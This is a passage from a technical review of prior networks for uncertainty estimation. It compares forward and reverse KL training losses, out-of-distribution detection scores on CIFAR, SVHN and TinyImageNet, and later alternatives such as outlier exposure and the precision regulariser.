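Here the sum runs over the labels k. The left side is the average of ln π_c under the network's output, and the right side is its average under the mixture M. For the first class, the average is −0.02 under the target (101, 1, 1) and −5.21 under (1, 101, 1), so the average under M is −2.61. By symmetry, the second class has the same average under M. For the third class, the average is −5.21 under both targets. Solving the three conditions numerically gives concentration parameters of about (0.280, 0.280, 0.166) and a precision of about 0.73.

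A sharp Dirichlet centred on a probability of 0.5 has an average log-probability of about −0.7, so the precision has to be low for the average to reach −2.61. The output then includes many probability vectors in which the class has almost no chance, and its density concentrates at the corners and edges of the triangle. Malinin and Gales describe this Dirichlet as "inverted". Some of the density is at the third corner, so the mean of the output is (0.386, 0.386, 0.229), and the network gives a probability of 23% to a class that never occurs for this input.

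The forward KL strongly favours this result. Its average loss is about 3 for the inverted output and about 193 for the intended output, (51, 51, 1), which has almost no density in the corners where the targets are. Even a flat Dirichlet has a loss of only 6.6. The reverse KL favours the intended output, with a loss of 67 compared with 256 for the inverted one. The 67 is the constant from the derivation, which no output can reduce.

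The table adds an input for which all three classes are equally likely, and gives the best output under each loss:

| Input | Loss | Concentration parameters | Precision | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Either | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.10 | 0.008 | −7.27 |
| Two classes equally likely | Reverse | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.73 | 0.009 | −5.24 |
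| Two classes equally likely | Forward | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.62 | −4.27 |
| Three classes equally likely | Reverse | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 103 | 1.09 | 0.010 | −3.46 |
| Three classes equally likely | Forward | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 | −4.18 |
| Unfamiliar | Either | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.83 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Under the forward KL, an ambiguous but familiar input has more than twice the mutual information of an unfamiliar one, and a lower precision. A detector using either measure would therefore flag the familiar input first. Differential entropy still ranks the two correctly, because a density concentrated at the corners is far from flat. Malinin and Gales found this pattern with noisy digits in 2018.

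With the forward KL, even slight disagreement between labels lowers the precision. If 99% of the labels name the first class and 1% the second, the forward KL gives a precision of about 11 and a mean probability of about 93% for the first class. The reverse KL gives the parameters (100, 2, 1), which keep the precision at 103.

The forward KL affects accuracy less directly. A network that minimised it perfectly would still give the largest concentration parameter to the class with the highest true probability, so it would choose the same classes as one trained with the reverse KL. But for true probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0), the forward KL gives a mean of about (0.44, 0.34, 0.22), while the reverse KL gives (0.59, 0.40, 0.01). The forward KL shrinks the gap between the top two classes from 20 percentage points to about 10, so a smaller error in the fit is enough to change the prediction. Malinin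 and Gales say only that the spreading "can compromise predictive performance". On CIFAR-10, their networks trained with the forward KL made about twice as many errors as those trained with the reverse KL.

### What sets the precision

The reverse KL can be split into two parts. Malinin and Gales call one the reverse cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln Dir(β̄) under the network's output. The other is minus the differential entropy of that output. For the 2019 targets, and leaving out constants, the reverse cross-entropy is

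−β Σ p_c [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0)]

For large values of x, ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x). Substituting this gives approximately

β [ −Σ p_c ln π̂_c + Σ p_c (1 − π̂_c) / (2α_c) ]

where π̂_c = α_c / α_0. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. The reverse KL therefore already includes the term that Malinin and Gales had to add separately to the forward KL to get good accuracy, and gives it a weight of β.

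The second sum becomes smaller as the concentration parameters grow, so it pushes the precision up. The differential entropy has the opposite effect, because a sharper Dirichlet has a lower entropy and the loss includes that entropy with a minus sign. To see where the two balance, suppose that the mean already matches the true probabilities and that none of these is close to zero. The second sum is then (K − 1)/(2α_0), and the differential entropy is roughly a constant minus ((K − 1)/2) ln α_0. The part of the loss that depends on the precision is

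β(K − 1)/(2α_0) + ((K − 1)/2) ln α_0

The approximation is lowest at α_0 = β. The exact optimum is α_0 = β + K, the sum of the averaged parameters 1 + βp_c over the K classes. The difference matters little when β is much larger than K.

The target precision is thus the same for every familiar input, however ambiguous it is. Ordinary cross-entropy leaves the precision undetermined, and the reverse KL fixes it at a value that the designer has chosen. In *Regression Prior Networks*, Malinin and colleagues interpret this choice in terms of Bayes' rule. The target is the distribution one would reach by starting from a prior and counting each training label β times. For a flat Dirichlet prior, the loss on one example with label y can be written as

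β × (average of −ln π_y under the output) + KL[output || flat Dirichlet] + constant

This has the same form as the usual objective in variational inference, where one term rewards fitting the data and the other penalises moving away from the prior. For an OOD input, β is 0 and only the penalty remains.

The parameter of 1 that every class receives also smooths the target's mean, more so as the number of classes grows. With β = 100 and K classes, the mean for a clear input gives the correct class a probability of 101/(100 + K), which is 98% for three classes, about 50% for 100 and 34% for 200. Malinin and Gales used β = 100 for data sets with 100 and 200 classes. With that many classes, the correct class still has by far the largest probability, but that probability is no longer a sensible estimate of how often the classifier will be right.

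Averaging the parameters also determines the target at the edge of the familiar region. Suppose an input is equally likely in the labelled data and the OOD data, and the OOD term of the loss has weight γ. The combined target parameters are then 1 + βp_c/(1 + γ). For a clear example of the first of three classes, this gives (51, 1, 1) when γ = 1 and about (10, 1, 1) when γ = 10. The precision falls smoothly from the familiar region to the unfamiliar one, and γ controls where it falls.

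For SVHN, Malinin and Gales set γ, the weight on the OOD term, to 1 with the forward KL and 10 with the reverse KL. They may have increased it because the reverse KL gives smaller losses. A confident output on an OOD input has a loss of only about 6.6 with the reverse KL, compared with 141 with the forward KL. Without a larger weight, the OOD term would probably have much less influence on training.

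### The experiment with three overlapping classes

Malinin and Gales tested the argument on the version of the 2018 synthetic data in which three Gaussian classes in a plane overlap heavily. The OOD training points formed a thin shell around the labelled data. They trained one network with each loss, using β = 100 for the labelled points, β = 0 for the OOD points and γ = 1, and mapped the total uncertainty, the expected data uncertainty and the mutual information over the plane.

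With the forward KL, total uncertainty was as high along class boundaries and where classes overlap as it was outside the training data. The expected data uncertainty was uniform over the region covered by the training data, although the true value varies a lot there. Mutual information was higher along class boundaries than outside the training data.

With the reverse KL, the expected data uncertainty was highest where the classes overlap, and mutual information was low inside the familiar region and high outside it.

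The calculated values in the table above closely match these maps. Under the forward KL, the expected data uncertainty is 0.45 when two classes are equally likely and 0.44 when all three are, so it would look almost uniform wherever classes overlap. Under the reverse KL, it rises from 0.73 with two classes to 1.09 with three.

With both losses, differential entropy was low inside the familiar region and high outside it. The problem could therefore go unnoticed in 2018, when the plots for the synthetic data showed only the entropy of the mean and the differential entropy. With the reverse KL, differential entropy also followed the overlap between classes, and Malinin and Gales concluded that it behaves like a measure of total uncertainty. In the table, it rises steadily from −7.27 for a clear input to −3.46 for a three-way tie. The best measure for detection may therefore depend on the loss.

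This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the two networks differed only in the loss and the maps show the specific errors that the theory predicts. But the experiment used a single data set with two input dimensions and three classes, and the results are pictures without error rates. The reverse KL also leaves open what a network should output for unfamiliar inputs. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Nandy and colleagues argued in 2020 that different kinds of uncertainty can still be confused under this loss, and proposed a different target.

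### When conflicting labels share an output

The derivations average over the labels that occur with the same input. In a typical image data set, each photograph occurs once and has one label, so the mixture M has a single component and both losses are lowest at the same output, such as (101, 1, 1). A network flexible enough to memorise every label could in principle reach zero loss on the labelled data with either direction of the KL divergence.

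The difference appears only if the network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so that neighbouring examples with different labels influence the same Dirichlet. This assumption is reasonable, and ordinary cross-entropy relies on it too, since a classifier that memorised every label would not learn the true class probabilities. The assumption clearly holds in the synthetic experiment, because the overlapping classes mix closely in the plane. For photographs, whether it holds depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the length of training, so the derivation alone can't predict how much a given image classifier will gain from the reverse KL.

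Whether an input is ambiguous also depends on how much the network has learned. At the start of training, a network with ten equally common classes cannot tell any of them apart, so every input is ambiguous to it. The best constant output under the forward KL has a precision of about 2.7, well below the 10 of the flat Dirichlet used as the OOD target, while the best constant output under the reverse KL has a precision of 110. A network trained with the forward KL therefore begins by moving towards very low precision on its labelled data, and has to reverse this as it learns to separate the classes. This may partly explain why it loses accuracy even on CIFAR-10, where few images are truly ambiguous.

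### When the target distribution is available

Malinin and Gales limit their conclusion to training from labels. They consider the forward KL a sensible loss when the parameters of the correct target Dirichlet, or samples from it, are available for every input. This is the case in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), which trains a prior network to imitate an ensemble. It treats the ensemble members' predictions as samples and fits the Dirichlet by maximum likelihood, which on average amounts to minimising the forward KL. If the members all predict something close to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the samples lie midway between two corners of the simplex, so the target has one peak in the right place and covering it does no harm.

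Later work found that this is not always enough in practice. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) trained prior networks to imitate ensembles on image classification with 1,000 classes and on translation with a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces. They had samples for every input, but training did not begin to converge with either maximum likelihood or the forward KL. They instead built a Dirichlet with roughly the same mean and spread as the ensemble's predictions and minimised the reverse KL to it, which worked.

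Their reason for the change had nothing to do with mixtures, as they point out themselves. It concerned the gradients, which determine how strongly each logit changes during training. For a logit z_k, the gradients are

Forward KL: α_k [ψ(α_k) − ψ(α_0) − ψ(β_k) + ψ(β_0)]

Reverse KL: α_k [(α_k − β_k) ψ′(α_k) − (α_0 − β_0) ψ′(α_0)]

where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. Ryabinin and colleagues compared the gradient for the likely class with the gradients for the many unlikely ones. Under the forward KL, the share of the likely class shrinks as the number of classes grows, so training concentrates on the exact probabilities of classes that hardly matter. Under the reverse KL, its share grows at first and then levels off.

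The 2019 targets lead to the same problem. Suppose a network starts from a flat Dirichlet and β = 100. With 1,000 classes, the forward KL gradient has a magnitude of about 5 for the correct class and a total of about 95 across the 999 wrong classes. For the reverse KL, these magnitudes are about 164 and 100. With ten classes, they are about 3 and 22 for the forward KL, and about 154 and 95 for the reverse KL.

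This offers a second explanation for some of the 2019 results. Malinin and Gales attributed the difficulty of training on data sets with many classes to the mixture of targets, and a NeurIPS reviewer found this compelling. But more classes usually bring more confusion between classes and more wrong-class gradients, so we can't tell from poor results on such data sets which of the two is responsible. The experiment with three classes is better evidence for the mixture argument, because a long tail of unlikely classes can't be the cause when there are only three.

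Other researchers have since treated unstable training as a practical problem. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) also replaces maximum likelihood with a KL divergence to a fitted target, but its Gaussian version uses the forward direction. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes the reverse KL to a fitted Dirichlet as a remedy for poor convergence when there are very many classes.

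### Why "mode-seeking" is not the explanation

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Malinin and Gales suggested relating the two losses to the distinction between mean-seeking and mode-seeking in variational inference. The reverse KL is well known for mode-seeking, which means fitting one peak of a target distribution and ignoring the others. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) shows a benefit and a risk of this behaviour in a model that generates handwritten digits. Training with the reverse KL produced sharper digits than training with the forward KL did, but the researchers first trained the model with the forward KL for 20 epochs (passes through the data) to avoid mode collapse, in which a model leaves out part of the data.

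However, this account predicts the wrong output when applied directly to prior networks. Suppose training first computed the arithmetic mixture M and then minimised KL[q || M]. For the input with two equally likely classes, the corner Dirichlet (101, 1, 1) would have a loss of 0.69, compared with about 60 for (51, 51, 1). The network would therefore confidently predict one of the two classes, which is no better than the inverted Dirichlet.

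The 2019 loss instead computes the reverse KL to each target separately and averages the results. The corner Dirichlet matches one target exactly, but its reverse KL to the other is about 519, so its average loss is about 259, compared with 67 for (51, 51, 1). A low loss requires the output to place little probability where either target has very little density, and the best compromise lies midway between the corners.

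The usual term for the forward KL, "mean-seeking", is also misleading here. In the earlier Gaussian example, the mean-seeking fit had its highest density midway between the target's two peaks. But a Dirichlet density can be highest at the corners of the simplex, so here the forward KL produces a distribution with almost no density in the middle. The reverse KL gives the central peak because averaging the log densities of the targets produces a single Dirichlet, so there are no separate peaks to choose between.

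## Evidence on accuracy and out-of-distribution detection

In 2019 Malinin and Gales also compared the forward and reverse KL losses on three ten-class datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. They used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and trained each model five times from different random starting points. Both losses used the same target Dirichlets, without the cross-entropy term that the forward KL had needed in 2018. The five plain networks also served as an ensemble.

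### Error rates

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model misclassified, with a range of two standard deviations across the five runs.

| Data set | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 5.7 ± 0.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 ± 0.4 | 14.7 ± 0.4 | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 6.6 |
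| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 ± 0.6 | no result | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 ± 0.4 | no result | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 36.9 |

Prior networks trained with the reverse KL divergence were at least as accurate as plain networks. Their lead of 2.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to dropout, since the plain networks kept 50% of their units at each training step and the prior networks kept 70%. Training on out-of-distribution (OOD) images probably does not explain the whole lead, because the prior networks for TinyImageNet were trained without OOD images and were still slightly more accurate.

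The forward KL nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales write that its accuracy gets worse as data sets become more complex and have more classes, but all three data sets with results have ten classes, so the table supports only the claim about complexity. The comparison also makes the forward KL look worse than it was in its original form, since the 2018 network, which added a cross-entropy term, had an error of 8.5% on CIFAR-10. For data sets with few classes, the reverse KL's main benefit to accuracy is therefore that it works without a second loss.

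An independent replication was less favourable. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, also used VGG-16 and obtained CIFAR-10 errors of 11.7% with the forward KL, 9.4% with the reverse KL and 5.9% with a plain network. Part of the gap may be due to the optimiser, because they could train the prior networks only with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but trained the plain network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where every model used Adam, the reverse KL network was 1.2 and 2.0 points less accurate than the plain network. The effect of the reverse KL on accuracy therefore seems to depend on how well the rest of the training suits it.

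### Detection scores

For OOD detection, Malinin and Gales scored every model by mutual information. The CIFAR-10 prior networks had CIFAR-100 as their OOD training set, and the CIFAR-100 networks had TinyImageNet. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Training classes | OOD test set | Ensemble of five | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 98.2 ± 1.1 |
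| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 ± 1.7 | 95.7 ± 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 95.7 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | no result | 84.8 ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | no result | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | no result | 57.8 ± 0.4 |

For models trained on CIFAR-10, reverse KL beat forward KL at out-of-distribution detection by 4.1 points on LSUN and 3.3 on TinyImageNet. The difference on SVHN was smaller than the variation between runs.

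In theory, training with the forward KL gives ambiguous familiar inputs higher mutual information than unfamiliar ones, which makes mutual information a poor measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Nandy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction closely. With the forward KL, mutual information detected LSUN images with an AUROC of 72.6, compared with 94.9 for differential entropy from the same network. With the reverse KL, both measures reached 98.7. TinyImageNet showed the same pattern, with mutual information and differential entropy reaching 73.3 and 93.7 under the forward KL, and 97.8 and 97.7 under the reverse KL.

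This is the best evidence that the problem with the forward KL also occurs with photographs, and it comes from researchers who were promoting a different loss. Their results also allow a fairer comparison that uses differential entropy to score both networks, and the reverse KL still leads by about four points.

### The choice of OOD training images

The CIFAR-100 network perfectly distinguished LSUN images from in-distribution images, but it scored only 57.8 on CIFAR-10, little better than chance. An ensemble that had seen no out-of-distribution (OOD) images in training scored 76.5 on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attributed the network's low score to the classifier and its OOD training set, and expected a more accurate classifier and a more suitable OOD training set to improve it.

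One possible cause is the way the images were prepared. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, but TinyImageNet images are 64 pixels wide, so researchers have to shrink them for a CIFAR-100 network. Shrinking can leave consistent traces, such as slight blurring or jagged edges. If the loss is lower when outputs are flat for TinyImageNet and sharp for CIFAR-100, a network can reduce it by responding to those traces, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. Such a network would flag LSUN images as unfamiliar, because they also need shrinking, but accept CIFAR-10 images.

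The three scores fit this account. LSUN, the only test set that needed shrinking, scored 100.0, while SVHN and CIFAR-10 scored 84.8 and 57.8. However, Malinin and Gales do not say how they resized the images and did not compare resizing methods, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

The scores for the CIFAR-10 network are easier to trust. Its OOD training images came from CIFAR-100 and have the same size and style as the CIFAR-10 images, so the network had to learn differences in content to tell the two datasets apart.

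Nandy and colleagues ran the CIFAR-100 experiment with the same architecture, loss and β of 100, but took their OOD training images from CIFAR-10. The AUROC on LSUN was 89.3 instead of 100.0. Other training details may have differed too, but a drop of more than ten points shows that a single score is weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone.

They also trained a TinyImageNet classifier with 25,000 random ImageNet photographs as its OOD set. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the in-distribution and OOD training images probably had many subjects in common. With the reverse KL, this network scored 99.8 on LSUN and 99.6 on STL-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, but only 82.8 on CIFAR-10, which shows mostly the same kinds of object as STL-10. The researchers had again shrunk the LSUN and STL-10 images and enlarged the CIFAR-10 ones. Resizing can't explain all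 of the difference, though, because Textures, a set of close-up surface patterns that were also shrunk, scored 91.2.

A prior network that scores well on one set of photographs may not score well on another, so anyone deploying one would need to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar input they expect.

### Comparison with simpler classifiers

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Malinin and Gales had compared their method only with baselines they had implemented themselves, when OOD detection was a standard task with published results. The reviewer also noted that their plain network's 8.0% error on CIFAR-10 was twice the 4.0% of a wide residual network, a stronger architecture of the time. Malinin and Gales replied with more accuracy figures but no new OOD scores, and the reviewer still considered the evaluation insufficient. Another reviewer wanted results on larger data sets such as ImageNet, and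 a third asked how sensitive the results were to β and how Malinin and Gales had chosen γ, the weight on the OOD term.

The weak baseline may have mattered less than the reviewer feared. The plain network that Nandy and colleagues trained had a lower error than the 2018 plain network (5.9% versus 8.0%), but the two had similar out-of-distribution detection scores using entropy: 89.5 versus 88.7 on TinyImageNet, and 91.0 versus 91.4 on LSUN.

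A more serious gap, as in 2018, was the lack of a comparison with a plain classifier trained to output equal probabilities on the same OOD images. Nandy and colleagues included such a classifier, trained with outlier exposure. The table gives AUROCs for it and the other models, based on the largest class probability for the two softmax classifiers and mutual information for the prior network.

| Training classes | OOD test set | Plain network | Outlier exposure | Reverse KL |
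|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 72.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 91.3 | 82.8 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 89.5 | 82.5 |

Outlier exposure matched the prior network on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 3 to 9 points elsewhere. Using differential entropy raises the prior network's scores in the last two rows to 85.6 and 85.0, still well below those of outlier exposure. Most of prior networks' advantage over plain networks and ensembles in 2018 and 2019 seems to come from training on OOD images, which a softmax classifier can use at least as well.

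Nandy and colleagues also trained an even simpler detector, a network with only two outputs, "familiar" and "OOD", on the same two sets of images. It had a higher AUROC than the reverse-KL prior network on nine of ten combinations of training and test set, although some of the differences were small. The exception was Textures with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, where it scored 65.4 and the prior network scored 76.9.

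With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and STL-10 as the out-of-distribution set, the two-output network scored 93.7 and the prior network scored 82.2. But nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so the two-output network probably scored higher by recognising which dataset an image came from. The higher score may therefore be the worse result for a classifier that should accept any picture of a dog or a truck.

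The prior network trained with reverse KL was also worse at detecting its own misclassifications. When Nandy and colleagues used the largest class probability to predict which answers were wrong, the plain network had AUROCs of 93.3 on CIFAR-10, 86.8 on CIFAR-100 and 86.7 on TinyImageNet, while the prior network had 89.6, 79.3 and 81.9. Outlier exposure, which also trains on OOD images, stayed much closer to the plain network, with 92.0, 86.9 and 85.9, so training on OOD images is not enough to explain the drop.

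### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Nandy and colleagues argued that the reverse KL has its own flaw, because it can make inputs with overlapping classes hard to distinguish from OOD inputs. For a clear input, they reasoned, the loss gives one class a large concentration parameter and the others values far below 1, so the Dirichlet is extremely sharp. When classes overlap, the loss divides β among them, and each gets a moderate value of at least 1. The Dirichlet is then flatter and closer to the flat output for an OOD input.

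They illustrated this with two Dirichlets of precision 102. The parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) represent a clear input and (34, 34, 34) an ambiguous one. The ambiguous output has about twelve times the mutual information of the clear one, and its differential entropy is −3.45, compared with −199.1 for the clear output.

For a clear input, however, the reverse KL loss has the target (1, 1, 101), not the sharp example (0.01, 0.01, 101.98). The sharp example has a reverse KL of about 190 from this target, while even a completely flat Dirichlet has only about 141. The loss therefore strongly discourages parameters so far below 1.

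With three classes and β = 100, the outputs that minimise the loss have a mutual information of 0.008 for a clear input, 0.010 for a three-way tie and 0.265 for an unfamiliar input. Nandy and colleagues expected the problem to grow with the number of classes, so the table gives the loss-minimising outputs for 100 classes and the same β.

| Input | Concentration parameters | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
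|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 101 for one class, 1 for the rest | 200 | 0.209 | −426 |
| All classes equally likely | 2 each | 200 | 0.227 | −371 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 each | 100 | 0.418 | −359 |

For an ideal network, the objection fails when the score is mutual information or precision, because clear and ambiguous inputs get almost the same score and unfamiliar inputs get a very different one. The objection is stronger for differential entropy. With 100 classes, an input that could belong to any of them scores much closer to an unfamiliar input than to a clear one.

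The table also shows that, regardless of ambiguity, the relative gap in precision between familiar and unfamiliar inputs shrinks as classes are added. With K classes, the target for an unfamiliar input is a flat Dirichlet with a precision of K, and the target for a familiar input has a precision of β + K. If β stays at 100, the familiar precision is about 34 times the unfamiliar one with three classes, but only twice as high with 100 classes and one and a half times as high with 200. Small errors by the network are then more likely to change the ranking. This may be one reason why the reverse KL fell behind outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. A larger β would widen the gap, but Nandy and colleagues found that it also made the network harder to train.

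Trained networks do not behave like the ideal one, which would give all familiar inputs the same precision. Precision would then predict mistakes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50. In the reverse-KL networks that Nandy and colleagues trained, its AUROC was 88.7 on CIFAR-10, 73.1 on CIFAR-100 and 70.2 on TinyImageNet. Misclassified images did tend to get lower precision, as the objection predicts, even though its derivation is weak.

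Another possible explanation is that some OOD training images resemble familiar ones. CIFAR-100 contains foxes and wolves, and a blurred CIFAR-10 dog may look much like either. The loss lowers the precision wherever familiar and OOD training images look alike, and hard images are probably more common there. Nandy and colleagues' synthetic data support this explanation to some extent. Three classes overlapped heavily, the OOD points lay outside them, and mutual information distinguished overlap from unfamiliarity even in a model that gave flat outputs to OOD points. They found that the reverse KL behaved very similarly.

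### The precision regulariser

Nandy and colleagues proposed that the network should respond to unfamiliar inputs with a Dirichlet whose parameters are all well below 1, instead of a flat one, so that the density concentrates in the corners of the simplex. A Dirichlet with parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for example, has a mutual information of 0.84, about three times that of the flat Dirichlet. The forward KL unintentionally produces this same shape for ambiguous familiar inputs.

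Their loss trains the mean and the precision separately. For a labelled image it is

−ln P(y | x) − (λ_in / K) Σ σ(z_c)

and for an OOD image it is

cross-entropy to equal class probabilities − (λ_out / K) Σ σ(z_c)

where z_c is the logit for class c and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The cross-entropy terms are those of outlier exposure and determine the mean. The sigmoid terms are the precision regulariser. A positive λ_in pushes the logits of familiar images up, which raises the concentration parameters. A negative λ_out pushes the logits of OOD images below zero, so the parameters fall below 1.

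The loss uses a sigmoid instead of rewarding the precision itself, the sum of exp(z_c). That sum has no upper limit, so rewarding it would outweigh the cross-entropy and make classification worse. The sigmoid levels off when its input reaches about −5 or 5, and beyond those values the cross-entropy dominates.

The following AUROCs are for CIFAR-100 classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the OOD training set. The outlier exposure row uses entropy, and all other rows use mutual information.

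| Training method | TinyImageNet | STL-10 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 83.8 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 91.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| λ_in = 1.5, λ_out = 0.51 | 92.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| λ_in = 0, λ_out = −0.5 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| λ_in = 0.5, λ_out = 0 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| λ_in = 0.5, λ_out = −0.49 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.5 |

The full method, in the last row, beat the reverse KL by 7 to 11 points. Setting λ_out to zero, which removes the push below 1, lowered the scores by less than a point, so the corner-shaped outputs account for little of this gain. Most of it came from going back to cross-entropy and raising the precision for familiar images.

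When Nandy and colleagues kept the reverse KL but lowered the OOD target from 1 to 0.1 for every class, the score on LSUN fell from 89.3 to 82.2. The trained network often gave OOD images some parameters above 1 and others below 1, which can make its outputs resemble those for familiar images.

When trained on CIFAR-10, the full method scored 99.0 for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images from TinyImageNet and 99.3 for those from LSUN, slightly above outlier exposure. Its classification accuracy matched or slightly exceeded a plain network's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but was about three points lower on TinyImageNet. The method also reverses the meaning of differential entropy. The CIFAR-10 network gave LSUN images sharper distributions than in-distribution images, so detecting them by differential entropy gave an AUROC of 5.0. Someone who switched to this loss but kept an old threshold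 on differential entropy would reject the wrong images.

These results are good evidence that a Dirichlet network can beat outlier exposure with the same data. The evidence for the reverse KL is weaker, since it performed worst of the methods in the table.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) include prior networks in *probly*, their software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, but give no OOD scores for them. The benchmark does cover the 2018 evidential method and the posterior network, two close relatives that don't need OOD training images. The posterior network derives its concentration parameters from an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input.

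The benchmark distinguishes "near" test sets, whose images resemble the training data, from "far" ones. The AUROCs, converted to percentages, include the following:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Evidential deep learning | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
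| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

Both related methods performed worse than a plain network on all four tests, although some of the differences on CIFAR-10 were within the variation between runs. The credal wrapper, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible probability vectors, was among the best methods. These results suggest that outputting a Dirichlet is no advantage in itself, but they do not transfer directly to prior networks, because OOD training images made a large difference in every earlier comparison.

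Hofman and colleagues did not test the energy score, a popular detector that needs no special training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes it as the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_c). In a prior network that sum is the precision, so the energy score is the log-precision of an ordinary classifier treated as a Dirichlet model. The energy score therefore uses one of the quantities that prior networks introduced, but without the loss designed to control it.

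Ray's detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each training class. On CIFAR-10 it had an average AUROC of 94.8, compared with 88.3 for a deep ensemble and 89.7 for a method based on the nearest training images. Ray reports that it beat every baseline, including evidential deep learning. However, Ray calibrated the detector on 5,000 SVHN images and used the rest as one of the three test sets, so the average partly reflects prior exposure to the kind of image it had to detect.

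Some related methods also have accuracy problems. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) reports that one version of the 2018 evidential method reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40% below a softmax classifier. That method computes each concentration parameter as 1 plus a non-negative amount of evidence. When an example produces zero evidence for every class, the gradient is also zero, so the network learns nothing from that example.

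Prior networks avoid this problem because their parameters are exp(z_c). A parameter of 1 corresponds to a logit of 0, where the exponential still has a slope of 1. This is consistent with the 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100 that Malinin and Gales reported for the reverse KL. Pandey and colleagues studied only methods that train without OOD data, because such data may not be available in practice. Prior networks need OOD data for training, which makes them hard to include in a benchmark that gives every method the same training set.

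## Whether the predicted spread measures lack of knowledge

Knowledge uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, while data uncertainty should stay the same. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that prior networks and most related methods meet neither requirement because of the loss they minimise.

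### A target that ignores the sample size

With the reverse KL, the targets for conflicting labels average to a single Dirichlet with parameters 1 + βp_c, where p_c is the true probability of class c. Shen and colleagues, who write ν for β, proved a general version of this result and examined what it implies about uncertainty. The data determine p_c, but the designer chooses β, and the formula does not depend on the number of training examples. Even a perfectly flexible network with unlimited data would therefore predict this Dirichlet, and β would still set its width.

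The table gives the resulting uncertainties for three classes. The clear input always belongs to the first class, so its true data uncertainty is 0. The ambiguous input belongs to the first or second class with equal probability, so its true data uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693.

| β | Clear input, expected data uncertainty | Clear input, mutual information | Ambiguous input, expected data uncertainty | Ambiguous input, mutual information |
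|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.471 | 0.065 | 0.842 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.008 | 0.732 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0008 | 0.699 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.00008 | 0.694 | 0.00009 |

Both uncertainty estimates depend on β. The estimate of data uncertainty approaches the true value only when β is large, and the mutual information falls roughly tenfold each time β rises tenfold.

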